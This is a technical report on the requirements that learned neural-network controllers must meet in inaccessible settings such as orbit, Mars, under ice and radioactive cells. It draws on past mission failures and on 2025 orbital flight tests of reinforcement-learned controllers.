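# Reliability, interpretability and resilience requirements for learned controllers in inaccessible environments

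## What changes when nobody can reach the machine?

A learned controller is software that steers a machine using behaviour acquired through training, rather than rules that engineers wrote. The training uses recorded data or simulation. Most learned controllers are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until the outputs suit the task. Engineers have begun to fly such controllers on small satellites, and nuclear regulators have begun to ask how they would assess one. Spacecraft, nuclear robots, and vehicles under polar ice or in the deep sea all work in inaccessible environments, where people cannot repair, retrieve or take over the machine in time to prevent a loss.

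When a robot that learned to walk in simulation stumbles on a real floor, somebody can pick it up, and the team can add whatever the simulator lacked and train it again. Engineers call the difference between behaviour in the simulator and in the real machine the simulation-to-reality gap, and they usually close it through repeated failure. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) accept that trial and error may work for robots on Earth but find that space leaves far less room for failure. If nobody can reach the robot, most of the evidence that it will work has to exist before the first real attempt.

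### From sensor to motor

A controller works in a loop. Estimation software uses noisy sensor measurements to estimate the machine's state (where it is, which way it faces and how fast it turns). The controller compares this estimate with the desired state and computes a command, which actuators such as motors and thrusters carry out. The sensors then measure again, and the loop repeats. Because each command changes what the sensors measure next, a small error can shrink or grow over many passes, and examining a single command isn't enough to tell which will happen.

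A good running example is the satellite in Hobbs and colleagues' case study, a 6U CubeSat (the volume of six ten-centimetre cubes) in a circular low Earth orbit. Its sensor is fixed to the body, so the whole satellite has to turn to point it. The controller has to keep the sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. If the Sun is θ degrees from the target direction, a sensor that stays within 30 degrees of the target can point at most θ + 30 degrees away from the Sun, so the controller can meet both requirements only when θ is at least 15. When the Sun is closer than that to the target direction, the controller has to give up the target to protect the sensor.

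Several layers of software connect an operator's request to the motors that carry it out. In the system Hobbs and colleagues describe, a mission planner, traditionally a person, chooses the tasks. A task-execution layer turns each task into a request for a route, and a path planner returns waypoints, which for the CubeSat are directions to face. A trajectory layer converts the waypoints into attitude (orientation) commands. Finally, a low-level controller sets the speeds of the reaction wheels, motor-driven flywheels that turn the satellite one way by accelerating in the opposite direction.

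A learned controller's policy is the function that turns its observations into commands, and engineers can put it at more than one of these layers. In the CubeSat, the network produces waypoints and other software controls the wheels. A team at the University of Würzburg put its network at the bottom layer, where it commanded the actuators directly. If a network produces a bad waypoint, the conventional software below it can still limit how fast the satellite turns, but a bad command from a bottom-layer policy goes straight to the motors unless engineers add run-time assurance, a simpler, trusted mechanism that checks commands during operation.

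Learning normally stops before launch. The CubeSat's network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. This takes thousands to millions of simulated runs on a powerful computer on the ground. The satellite carries only the finished network, with its connection strengths fixed, so the same observation always yields the same command. Such networks are small enough for an embedded computer to run easily. Hobbs and colleagues give two to six hidden layers (those between input and output) of 32 to 512 units each, or about a thousand to 1.3 million connections among the hidden layers.

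The alternative is a system that keeps learning during operation. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says that continuous learning helps a system adapt to new surroundings, but that its behaviour can drift and become unsafe. The report therefore assumes pre-trained systems unless it states otherwise. Hobbs and colleagues expect periodic updates from the ground to come next, and training in orbit to come later, if at all. Their framework does not attempt to verify learning in orbit. Freezing a network means that engineers test the same version that flies. But a frozen network trained on a satellite with healthy wheels will keep issuing commands for healthy wheels after one of them wears out, unless the training covered worn wheels or another part of the system compensates.

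### Four kinds of distance

Earth orbit is the mildest case. Radio reaches a low satellite in milliseconds, and the difficulty is mostly that the satellite is rarely in view of any one ground station. A satellite 500 kilometres up orbits in about 95 minutes and stays above a given station's horizon for about twelve minutes at best, so an operator with a single station may wait hours for the next pass. Repair is seldom practical, though some operators may be able to replace a lost satellite. An operator with its own rockets can send up the next satellites three days after a loss, according to a comment in Semiconductor Engineering's *Extra Safety Measures Needed For Aerospace ICs*, while a smaller company that spent a year or two on its satellite suffers a serious setback.

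On Mars, the signal delay alone rules out steering from Earth. According to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*, a signal takes about 3 to 22.4 minutes each way, so a round trip takes about 6 to 45 minutes. The planet's rotation also hides a rover from Earth for about 12 hours a day. Direct transmission is slow, at about 500 to 32,000 bits per second according to *Communications With Earth*, an older NASA page. Rovers therefore send most of their data through orbiters, at up to 2 million bits per second, during passes of about eight minutes.

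Every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars. NASA sent no commands to its Mars fleet from 11 to 25 November 2023, because hot gas from the Sun could corrupt a command and cause unexpected behaviour. NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* says the agency expected to hear nothing from the fleet for two of those days. The next pause ran from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026, according to Mars Daily's *NASA team presses MAVEN recovery before Mars solar conjunction*.

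Communication is in some ways harder under water than in space. Radio waves travel only a few metres through water and light no more than about 100 metres, so longer links rely on sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. Li, Chitre and Stojanovic (2025), in *Underwater acoustic communications*, put the capacity of an acoustic link at a few kilobits per second over 10 kilometres, which sound takes almost seven seconds to cover. A ship directly above a deep vehicle gets a better link than one off to the side because vertical links have much less distortion, and engineers have sent video over them.

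A vehicle under ice may have no ship above it, and it cannot surface to fix its position by satellite, send data or receive commands. *Communicating Under Sea Ice*, from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, names this inability to surface as the biggest obstacle to under-ice work in the Arctic. *Long Range Acoustic Communications and …* (2016) reports that buoys with transmitters hung 100 metres below the Arctic ice have reached vehicles more than 400 kilometres away, but at only several bits per second. Sound takes nearly four and a half minutes to travel 400 kilometres, longer than a radio signal takes to arrive from Mars at its closest.

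Loss of contact can also last far longer than at Mars. An Argo float, which drifts with the current and does not steer, spent eight months beneath two Antarctic ice shelves without satellite contact before it surfaced and sent its data. "We got lucky," the oceanographer Steve Rintoul said in CSIRO's *Robot float survives Antarctic ice* (2025). Retrieval depends on the machine coming back by itself. University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* reports that when the seven-metre research vehicle Ran missed its meeting point, searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones all failed.

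In radioactive cells, by contrast, people can be close by with a good link and still be unable to go in. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) describes an exercise in which human operators controlled every robot remotely, by radio or cable, using live video and relay stations inside the building. Such work stops when the video fails, as happened in 2024 during an attempt to retrieve melted fuel from the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan (ABC News, *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample*).

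At nuclear sites, radiation limits how long a machine can work. Dose rates run from a few times the natural background to many sieverts per hour, according to *Towards Robotically Supported Decommissioning of Nuclear Sites* (2017), and semiconductor electronics are the most vulnerable part. CBS News reported in 2017 that two cameras on a cleaning robot at Fukushima failed after two hours, when the robot's total exposure reached its limit of 1,000 sieverts. The plan had allowed ten hours. World Nuclear News' *Robot surveys Fukushima Daiichi containment vessel* reports that another robot there got stuck where the dose rate was about 210 sieverts per hour, and that its operator, Tepco, disconnected the cable and left it. A glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, is a less harsh environment. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a robot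 arm that enters through the port meant for a worker's hands, inside a protective sleeve, but notes that the arm's performance is more likely to degrade the longer it stays near the material.

| Setting | One-way delay | Data rate | Silence | Repair or retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | Milliseconds | Varies with radio and ground station | Often hours, with one station | Seldom practical; some operators can replace |
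| Surface of Mars | 3 to 22.4 minutes | 500 to 32,000 bit/s direct; up to 2 Mbit/s by orbiter | About 12 hours a day without a direct line; two weeks or more without commands every two years | None |
| Under ice or at depth | 7 seconds over 10 km; over 4 minutes at 400 km | A few kbit/s over 10 km; several bit/s at 400 km | Eight months for one float | Mostly if the vehicle returns to open water |
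| Radioactive cell | Negligible by cable | Enough for live video | None while the link holds | Possible in some cells, at the price of contamination or dose |

The case for autonomy differs between settings. A Mars rover or an under-ice vehicle has to act on its own because help would arrive too late. In a radioactive cell, an operator can usually watch and intervene, so a learned controller is worth using there only if it does the work better or faster than a person with a joystick.

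### Contact, control and the machine itself

Operators cannot tell much about a machine's condition from silence alone. The Argo float lost contact for eight months but kept taking measurements. Loss of control means that the machine no longer does what its own software or its operators command, even if messages still get through. Loss of the machine means that it will be of no further use to anyone.

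NASA's Mars orbiter MAVEN went through all of these. On 6 December 2025 it passed behind the planet with every subsystem apparently normal, and no signal came when it emerged. A recovered fragment of data indicated that it was in safe mode and rotating unusually fast. A review board concluded that the rotation had led to the batteries draining, and in June 2026 NASA declared the spacecraft unrecoverable, with the root cause still under investigation. The order matters when designing a controller, because a machine that loses contact needs only to keep operating sensibly, but if it loses control, it must regain control before its power runs out.

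### When waiting is safe

A satellite in trouble can usually stop work and enter safe mode, a minimal state in which it protects itself and waits for instructions. According to NASA's *Fault Protection*, a spacecraft entering safe mode ends its stored sequence of commands, switches off non-essential equipment and, with some exceptions, keeps a two-way radio link open. NASA's *Initialization*, part of the agency's software handbook, adds the conditions that make waiting possible: stable temperature and orientation, at least as much power coming in as going out, and no need for prompt commands. Under rules from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, a spacecraft should be able to stay in this state for as long as its schedule of contacts requires, typically 14 days. The most recent pause at Mars was longer, at 18 days.

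In safe mode, the CubeSat could turn its solar panels towards the Sun and contact the ground. A large part of safe mode's appeal is that conventional software can do this without the neural network. Safe mode still has to be designed correctly. NASA's investigators traced the loss of an earlier satellite, Lewis, to a technically flawed safe mode. On the CubeSat, engineers would need to mount the sensor so that it doesn't face the Sun when the panels do.

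A satellite loses little by waiting because sunlight keeps supplying it with power. A submerged vehicle in open water can wait at the surface, but one under ice cannot, and its battery drains while it waits. A robot that halts in a radioactive cell keeps absorbing radiation. Under ice or in a radioactive cell, a controller that stops whenever it is uncertain may be as likely to lose the machine as one that continues carelessly.

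Some manoeuvres leave no time to wait for help from the ground. NASA's *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* cites JPL's definition of mission-critical events as sequences that must succeed for the mission to reach its goals. Its examples include orbit insertion and parachute deployment during a landing. A spacecraft that shuts down its engine halfway through an orbit insertion may fly past the planet, and the ground cannot intervene in time because signals take too long to travel. When the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, the news took 11 minutes and 22 seconds to reach Earth, according to NASA JPL's *The Mars Relay Network Connects Us to NASA's Martian Explorers*.

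During a critical event such as a landing, stopping would itself cause a loss, so the spacecraft needs fail-operational behaviour, the ability to complete the action after a fault. JPL's rules require fault protection to try to restore the functions needed for the event in time to complete it, and require the design to tolerate a computer restart partway through. A spacecraft with several computers may ignore the one that failed, but one with a single computer may have to reboot during the event. A learned controller landing a spacecraft would need a fallback that can also land it, which is much harder to build than one that points solar panels at the Sun.

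### What the terms mean for one satellite

Reliability is the probability of working as required for a stated time under stated conditions. A reliability claim for the CubeSat might give the probability that the sensor stays at least 45 degrees from the Sun for one year, in the planned orbit, with all wheels working. The probability is meaningless without that period and those conditions. "As required" needs an equally careful definition, because a satellite that abandons its target when the Sun comes within 15 degrees of that target is working correctly. A test that counted every departure from the target as a failure would penalize the controller for protecting the sensor.

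Resilience is the ability to keep or regain essential functions after damage or unforeseen conditions. If a reaction wheel jams, a resilient CubeSat might lose accurate pointing but still keep the sensor away from the Sun. A group of machines can be resilient even if one of its members is not. According to NASA, the Mars orbiters together relayed an average of about 3,080 megabits a day through 2025, and about 3,190 a day from February to May 2026, after NASA had lost contact with MAVEN.

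Suppose ground staff see the CubeSat turn away from its target. The network may have responded to the Sun's position, or to some other signal that happened to accompany the Sun in every training run. Both explanations fit the movement, but they predict different behaviour in the next unusual situation. Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out why a controller acts as it does, and here it would mean being able to tell these explanations apart. ONR's report treats the opacity of machine-learning systems as a significant challenge for assurance, because it makes their actions hard to interpret and their malfunctions hard to explain.

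A system's operational design domain is the documented range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. For the CubeSat, this includes the type of orbit, the rates of rotation, the quality of the sensor readings and the state of the wheels. An input is out of distribution if it is unlike the examples used to train the network. A satellite may be inside its operational design domain and still meet an out-of-distribution input, such as a combination of rotation and sensor noise that no simulation produced.

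An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For the CubeSat, the main claim might be that the Sun will not damage the sensor during the mission. Narrower claims about the network, the wheels and the safe mode would support it, each with its own tests or analyses and its assumptions. One assumption might be that ground staff will notice a fault and respond within 14 days, which is reasonable for a satellite that can stay in safe mode that long. The same network on a Mars lander would need a different argument, because the landing would be over before any response from Earth could arrive.

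## What has gone wrong on machines beyond reach?

Operators were losing autonomous machines in inaccessible environments long before anyone proposed controlling one with a neural network. The inquiries that followed are useful because they compare what the software computed with what was actually happening, and explain why the protections worked or failed. The six cases below date from 1999 to 2024, with two losses under Antarctic ice counted as one case.

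| Machine | Task | Outcome | Main cause | Contributing causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, 1999 | Running a space probe | Stopped issuing commands; recovered | Timing fault | None reported |
| DART, 2005 | Approaching a satellite | Hit the satellite | Wrong state estimate | Late change, untested conditions |
| Schiaparelli, 2016 | Landing on Mars | Crashed | Wrong state estimate | Untested conditions |
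| Hakuto-R, 2023 | Landing on the Moon | Crashed | Late change | Wrong state estimate, untested conditions |
| Ingenuity, 2024 | Short flight on Mars | Never flew again | Untested conditions | Wrong state estimate |
| Autosub2, 2005, and Ran, 2024 | Surveys under ice | Never returned | Unknown | Unknown |

None of the investigators or operators describes a learned controller. The Remote Agent was an older kind of artificial intelligence that reasoned from rules and models engineers had encoded. DART followed a pre-programmed sequence. The accounts of Schiaparelli, Hakuto-R and Ingenuity describe conventional estimation software, and the University of Gothenburg describes its vehicle *Ran* as pre-programmed. The abstract of the Autosub2 inquiry does not specify what kind of controller steered the vehicle, though a trained network would have been unusual in 2005. The cases are therefore no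 evidence of how often learned controllers fail. They are evidence about the architecture around a controller, the assumptions behind it and how engineers test it, all of which a learned controller also depends on.

### A signal in the gap

In May 1999 NASA gave a program called the Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a probe that was testing new technologies, for a planned two days. Operators sent goals, and the program made its own plans, carried them out and diagnosed faults. On the second morning it failed to order the engine to stop thrusting. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) traces the failure to two parts of the program that ran in parallel and signalled to each other.

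One part of the program checked for new signals and, if it found none, slept until the next one arrived. In flight, a signal arrived between the check and the sleep, so that part went to sleep waiting for a signal that had already come. The other part was waiting for a reply, so neither could continue. Programmers normally prevent such a deadlock with a critical section, a stretch of code that nothing else may interrupt, but the program had none at this point.

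Thousands of runs on the ground had never produced the deadlock. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that it did not appear in more than 300 hours of system-level testing either. Two years before the flight, they had found the same kind of error in another part of the program by model checking, in which a computer works through every possible order of events in a simplified model of the code. The programmers wrote the faulty section after that check. After the failure, the team received the source code without being told where the fault was and found the deadlock in a weekend.

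More hours of the same tests might not have helped, because the order of events depends on details of the computer and on whatever else is running. Engineers need to examine the possible orderings systematically, at least in the parts of the software that everything else waits on. This also applies to a learned controller, even when its network is frozen, because the conventional software around it determines when each observation arrives and each command leaves.

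Deep Space 1 survived because the Remote Agent had a "safety net". A single command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, could disable the program completely. The probe was also in no danger, so operators could take their time. In *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, Rayman recalls that the team avoided any action that might compromise the diagnosis. Engineers found the cause by that afternoon and wrote a repair, but the project decided not to send it because they had not tested it enough. Three days later the unrepaired program ran a new six-hour plan and met the remaining objectives. The same deadlock during a landing would probably have destroyed the spacecraft.

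### Acting correctly on the wrong position

DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, unrelated to NASA's later asteroid-impact mission) was supposed to approach the MUBLCOM satellite without help from the ground. It hit the satellite less than 11 hours into a 24-hour mission. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the navigation software estimated at the moment of collision that DART was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second, when it was actually closing at 1.5 metres per second.

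The software repeatedly predicted DART's position and speed and compared the predictions with measurements. When the two differed too much, it discarded the prediction and restarted from a GPS receiver's readings. The receiver's velocity readings were wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so each new prediction drifted until it triggered another restart, about once every three minutes. Engineers had set the gain, which controlled how much weight the measurements received, too low for the prediction to recover. DART used fuel on corrections it did not need.

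Near the satellite, DART was supposed to switch to a sensor that could measure distance. It would switch only if it passed through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, which it missed by less than two metres. From then on it had accurate information about the satellite's direction but none about its distance, and it flew straight into the satellite. The collision-avoidance software started 83 seconds before the impact but used the same false position and speed estimates. Nobody on the ground could intervene because DART had no means of receiving commands, which its designers considered consistent with a demonstration of autonomy.

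Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, crashed on Mars in October 2016 even though it had plenty of correct measurements. As its parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The inquiry board's timeline, reproduced by West East Space, shows that the software then assumed a steady rotation at the sensor's maximum rate, while the lander was swinging back and forth. The software added up this false rotation and calculated an orientation that was wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down. The error remained even though the swinging soon died away.

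ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) confirms that the lander's radar was working correctly. The radar measured distances along its beams. Software converts such a distance to a height by multiplying it by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical, which is negative for angles between 90 and 180 degrees. If a beam points straight down from 3.7 kilometres and the software has the angle wrong by 165 degrees, the computed height is about 3.6 kilometres below the ground. No part of the software checked whether the height was plausible. The lander released its parachute and fired its thrusters for three seconds, instead of the 30 that ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives as the plan. It then fell from about 3.7 kilometres and struck the surface at roughly 150 metres per second.

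One safeguard did detect the trouble when the software's comparison of the radar with the rotation sensor failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had reasoned that landing was impossible without the radar, so the software then accepted the radar data anyway. The lander did have to carry on, but it was a mistake to treat the radar as the only thing that could be wrong and never to question the orientation. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reports that the inquiry thought a safe landing would still have been possible at this point with other checks.

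NASA's investigators recommended that future spacecraft like DART carry a collision-avoidance sensor completely independent of the main navigation sensors. Any protection around a learned controller should likewise use information that does not come from the estimate it is checking. If a network and its run-time assurance both use the same wrong altitude, the assurance offers little protection against the network's mistake. Sometimes a simple physical fact is enough to catch an error, such as that a lander hanging from a parachute cannot be underground.

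### When the plan changes after the tests

Hakuto-R, built by the Japanese company ispace, descended towards the Moon on 25 April 2023. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, explains that when the lander crossed the rim of the Atlas crater, its laser rangefinder correctly measured a drop of about three kilometres in the ground below. The software was designed to filter out abrupt changes in altitude in case the rangefinder failed, so it classed the reading as a fault and ignored the instrument from then on. According to SpaceNews, the software registered the lander as being on the surface when it was still five kilometres up. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

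The filter worked as designed, but it had been designed for different terrain. ispace (2023) found that a major factor in the failure was its decision to change the landing site after completing the critical design review, the formal check of a finished design, in February 2021. The company ran many landing simulations before the flight, but they did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route.

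Hakuto-R's software rejected a correct measurement and kept a wrong estimate. DART's software restarted from a wrong measurement, and Schiaparelli's accepted a correct one but combined it with a wrong orientation estimate. No fixed rule about whether to prefer the sensor or the estimate would have saved all three spacecraft.

DART also suffered from a late change. After most of the tests with real hardware were over, engineers found a missing unit conversion in a simulation. They corrected it and lowered the gain as a result, but under pressure to launch they never tested the new value properly. NASA's investigators later showed that the original setting would have broken the cycle of restarts. An earlier code change had made the restarts depend on the GPS velocity, but most of the team didn't know this. The people testing the receiver thought its velocity output was unused, and the simulation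 modeled it as error-free.

The Remote Agent's team also faced a late change and handled it better. About two months before the flight, the Deep Space 1 project ruled out the planned six-day experiment, and the team compressed it to two days. This removed the idle time between activities, which made planning harder. Nayak and colleagues report that the team identified 25 moments at which the shape of a plan would change, ran 88 new tests around them and found two more bugs. The team calculated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, and prepared a procedure for such a failure. A review board also rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes to the software, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to leave a known bug in place and restrict the experiment so that the bug would not matter.

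After any late change to the software or the mission, engineers should identify and repeat the earlier tests that relied on what changed, or else restrict the machine to what they have tested. This is harder with a learned controller because retraining can alter every connection in a network, whereas a programmer can often confine a repair to a few lines of code. Test results from the old version may therefore not hold for the new one, even in situations unrelated to the change.

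### Ground with nothing to see

Ingenuity, a small helicopter, flew on Mars 72 times. Its navigation algorithm worked out how it was moving by tracking rocks and ridges in images from a downward-facing camera. NASA says engineers designed the system for flat ground with plenty of texture. By January 2024, the helicopter was flying over steep sand ripples with very few features.

Ingenuity's last flight, on 18 January, was a simple vertical hop to 12 metres. JPL's *Ingenuity's Hard Landing* gives the most likely sequence of events. The navigation system found too little to track, so the helicopter touched down with a high sideways speed, struck a sloping ripple, and pitched and rolled. The descent began 19 seconds into the flight, and communication stopped by 32 seconds. A photograph from February shows part of a rotor blade about 15 metres away. Investigators had no flight recorder to examine.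 SpaceNews reports that Håvard Grip, once the helicopter's chief pilot, attributed the accident to "degraded navigation due to visually bland terrain", possibly together with steep slopes.

Ingenuity had some protection against bad images because it stopped using the camera just before touchdown, a precaution JPL took out of concern about dust from the rotors. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars helicopter lands safely after serious inflight anomaly* credits this with saving an earlier flight. On the last flight it probably came too late to remove sideways speed that had already built up. There had also been a warning on 22 December 2023, when the helicopter crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had yet flown over. NASA's *Ingenuity’s View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* records a rough landing on that flight. Still, the helicopter had far outlasted its planned mission, so its operators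 could reasonably accept risks that would have been foolish on an early flight.

Schiaparelli's engineers had not expected the lander to leave the conditions they had tested. Their model of the parachute predicted much gentler motion than the lander experienced. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* reports that they ran no worst-case simulations, and that nobody firmly specified how the software should respond to an overloaded rotation sensor because they didn't expect that to happen. DART's engineers had considered what would happen if a navigation component failed completely, but not if it kept working and gave slightly wrong outputs.

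A faulty simulator does more damage when the controller is learned, because the fault can affect both training and testing. Had engineers trained a network to land Schiaparelli using the same parachute model, the network would never have been trained on violent swinging, and tests in the same simulator would not have exposed the gap. Engineers should therefore check the simulator against independent data as strictly as they check the controller. They also need a way to measure during operation whether the machine is still inside its operational design domain, and a tested response for when it leaves. On Ingenuity, the number of features in view could have served as such a measure. A helicopter already flying over bare sand has few good responses, so the measurement is best used before takeoff.

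### Losses that nobody can explain

Autosub2, a British underwater vehicle, disappeared on 16 February 2005 beneath about 250 metres of ice. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007) place it some 15 kilometres from the edge of Antarctica's Fimbulisen ice shelf. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, attributed the loss to a technical failure on the vehicle but could not identify the actual cause because nobody could recover it. Nobody knows what its software had computed. Fazackerley (2005), in *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'*, wrote that the vehicle tried to float to the surface but the ice blocked it. That detail needs some caution because her article appeared before the inquiry reported.

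Ran's operators worked up to difficult dives in stages, starting outside the ice and close to the seabed. Its project leader told the National Oceanography Centre (2024) that more than 40 missions under ice, including periods of over 24 hours without communication, had given the team confidence. The vehicle then did not return from the last planned dive of an expedition in early 2024. ITGC, an international research programme on the Thwaites Glacier, reports that it is very likely still under the Dotson Ice Shelf. Forty successful missions do not show that a vehicle is safe. The inquiry into Autosub2 led Griffiths and Trembanis to ask experts to estimate the chance of loss in different waters.

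These gaps distort the list of causes. Wrong state estimates appear in four of the six cases, but those four machines all sent data before they failed, so investigators could compare the estimate with the truth. If the same error happened under ice, investigators would have nothing to compare. Faults can also go unnoticed when a mission succeeds. Wall's *European Mars Lander Crashed Due to Data Glitch, ESA Concludes* quotes the agency's director general, Jan Woerner, as saying that if the sensor had not overloaded and Schiaparelli had landed, engineers would probably have missed its other weaknesses. Counting causes in such a list is therefore not a reliable way to measure how common each one is.

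A machine that may never come back should transmit the data needed to diagnose a failure while it still can. Schiaparelli was destroyed, but investigators used its transmissions to reconstruct the descent almost second by second. An under-ice vehicle can send far less, so its engineers have to decide in advance which few numbers would best distinguish one failure from another. If the controller is a neural network whose weights are fixed, the most valuable data are the network's version and the observations it received, because engineers can feed those observations to an identical copy and reproduce every command it gave.

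## Which learned controllers have already been used?

In 2025 and 2026, three teams used neural networks to control machines in orbit. The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) flew a robot inside the International Space Station, the University of Würzburg turned a small satellite, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) flew the CubeSat that is this report's running example. All three trained their networks by reinforcement learning in simulators on the ground, so the flights give some evidence of how well such training transfers to real machines.

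### Networks that see, suggest or steer

Many neural networks in space don't control anything. A Chinese constellation of 12 satellites runs ten AI models in orbit, according to EHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026). Two of the models, one for observing Earth and one for astronomy, each have eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). If one of these models misreads an image, its users get a wrong answer, but the error doesn't affect how the satellite flies.

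Other AI systems produce plans that people check before a machine acts on them, as with the AI-planned drives of the Mars rover Perseverance. In *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) used software to check the plans instead. Their robot, Astrobee, is a 30-centimetre cube that flies inside the station using electric fans. Conventional software called a solver finds a path for it by starting from a rough guess, normally a straight line, and improving it in rounds until the path avoids obstacles and respects limits on speed and force. The team used the solver to compute about 13,000 paths on the ground, then trained a network to predict the solver's answers.

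On 13 February 2025, the network supplied the solver's starting guesses on the station. This cut the number of rounds the solver needed by 60% when the robot had to rotate, and by 50% when it faced obstacles like those in training. A poor guess could waste time or leave the solver without an answer, but the solver still had to make every path meet the limits.

NRL, Würzburg and AFRL all ran their networks in closed-loop control, where the machine carries out the network's commands without anyone checking each one first.

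### A robot within an astronaut's reach

NRL engineers also used Astrobee. On 27 May 2025, they replaced the robot's ordinary motion controller with a network that set the robot's force and torque. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* that the robot performed eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes, including one failed attempt to dock.

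In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) trained the network on 10,000 simulated robots at once. At first, every goal lay half a metre away and the robot already faced the right way. Over 22 levels, the simulator then increasingly varied the goal, the final orientation and the robot's mass. In the training simulator, the network that flew got within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its goal in about 92% of trials, while a network trained without this gradual increase managed about 10%.

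Before the flight, the engineers tested the learned controller at NASA's Ames Research Center on an identical robot, which glides on a cushion of air over a two-metre granite table. The robot can slide and turn on the table but can't rise or tilt. It drifted sideways and twisted more than it did under the ordinary controller, as it had in simulation, but stayed within the limits for success. In flight, the robot stopped short of a half-metre target that it had slightly overshot in simulation.

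During the failed docking, the robot's software detected a position error beyond a preset limit and switched to the ordinary controller, which held the robot still. An operator started a second attempt, and the robot docked during a loss of signal. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot's estimate of its position was wrong, but they lack the data to be sure. If they are right, the same kind of fault caused DART to hit its target, though here it did no harm.

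Learning brought no clear benefit here. Chapin and colleagues found that the network performed worse than the ordinary controller, although the flight comparison used a simulated run of that controller. Training on varied robots is meant to help learned controllers cope with surprises, such as a change in mass. When Stewart and colleagues removed about seven of a simulated robot's nine kilograms, the robot oscillated on its way to the goal under the ordinary controller, but the network did no better overall.

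Astronauts on the International Space Station can pick up an Astrobee robot if something goes wrong, so the station is a good place to test a controller but isn't an inaccessible environment.

### Training a controller for InnoCube

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), whose title is short for the German for "learning attitude control", describes a neural network that turned the satellite InnoCube in orbit. The University of Würzburg developed the 4.2-kilogram satellite with the Technische Universität Berlin, and it launched in January 2025 into an orbit about 520 kilometres up. An earlier project, HOPAS, aimed to let a network adjust a conventional controller's commands aboard ESA's satellite OPS-SAT, but the project ran the full control loop only in simulation and on the ground.

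InnoCube's network takes in 39 numbers once a second and returns torques for the satellite's three reaction wheels. Most of the inputs describe how far the satellite is from its target orientation, how fast it is turning, how fast the wheels are spinning, and the magnetic field around it, each at two successive moments. Together with the previous command, these values show how the satellite is responding. The network has about 11,000 connections, making it roughly a millionth the size of each of the two large Chinese models. It runs in 38 milliseconds on a slow onboard chip.

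The last round of training ran for a billion steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight. The simulator varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% on each axis, and it also varied the orbit, the starting rotation and the sensor noise. Engineers call this domain randomization. A network that can handle thousands of slightly different satellites should also handle the real one, provided the real one differs in ways the engineers thought to vary.

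To measure the sensor noise, the team chilled a test model of the satellite in a vacuum chamber. They switched off the pumps and coolers, whose vibration and magnetic fields would have spoiled the readings, and recorded the output of the gyroscopes and magnetometers as the model warmed up. The team made the simulated noise 20% stronger than the measured noise.

After launch, InnoCube was more magnetic than expected, so Earth's magnetic field kept turning it. The team used recordings of its rotation to estimate both its magnetism and the errors in its gyroscopes. On one axis the gyroscope was off by 0.76 degrees per second, which would have added a false rotation of about 46 degrees every minute. The satellite's magnetic coils could cancel most of the magnetism, but on the worst axis about a quarter remained. A second set of coils would have removed the rest, but the team chose not to run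 it for safety reasons. Training had covered errors of up to 25%, so the real satellite was only just within that range.

### From the simulator to orbit

On 30 October 2025, the network turned the InnoCube satellite for the first time, during a single ground pass. It brought the satellite within one degree of the target on all three axes in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining four and a half minutes of the recording. The operators had tightened the limits on wheel speed and torque after launch, so the network flew under limits it had not been trained with. The team retrained it with the new limits before the main tests in December.

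The reaction wheels behaved in ways the simulator did not model. After switch-on, a wheel could take up to 20 seconds to respond, and the three wheels didn't always start together. Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes failed to respond to commands for several seconds, and its measured speed could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute when its actual speed had not changed. The team chose not to add these behaviors to the simulator and retrain the network, because they wanted to know whether it could cope with conditions that were not in its training.

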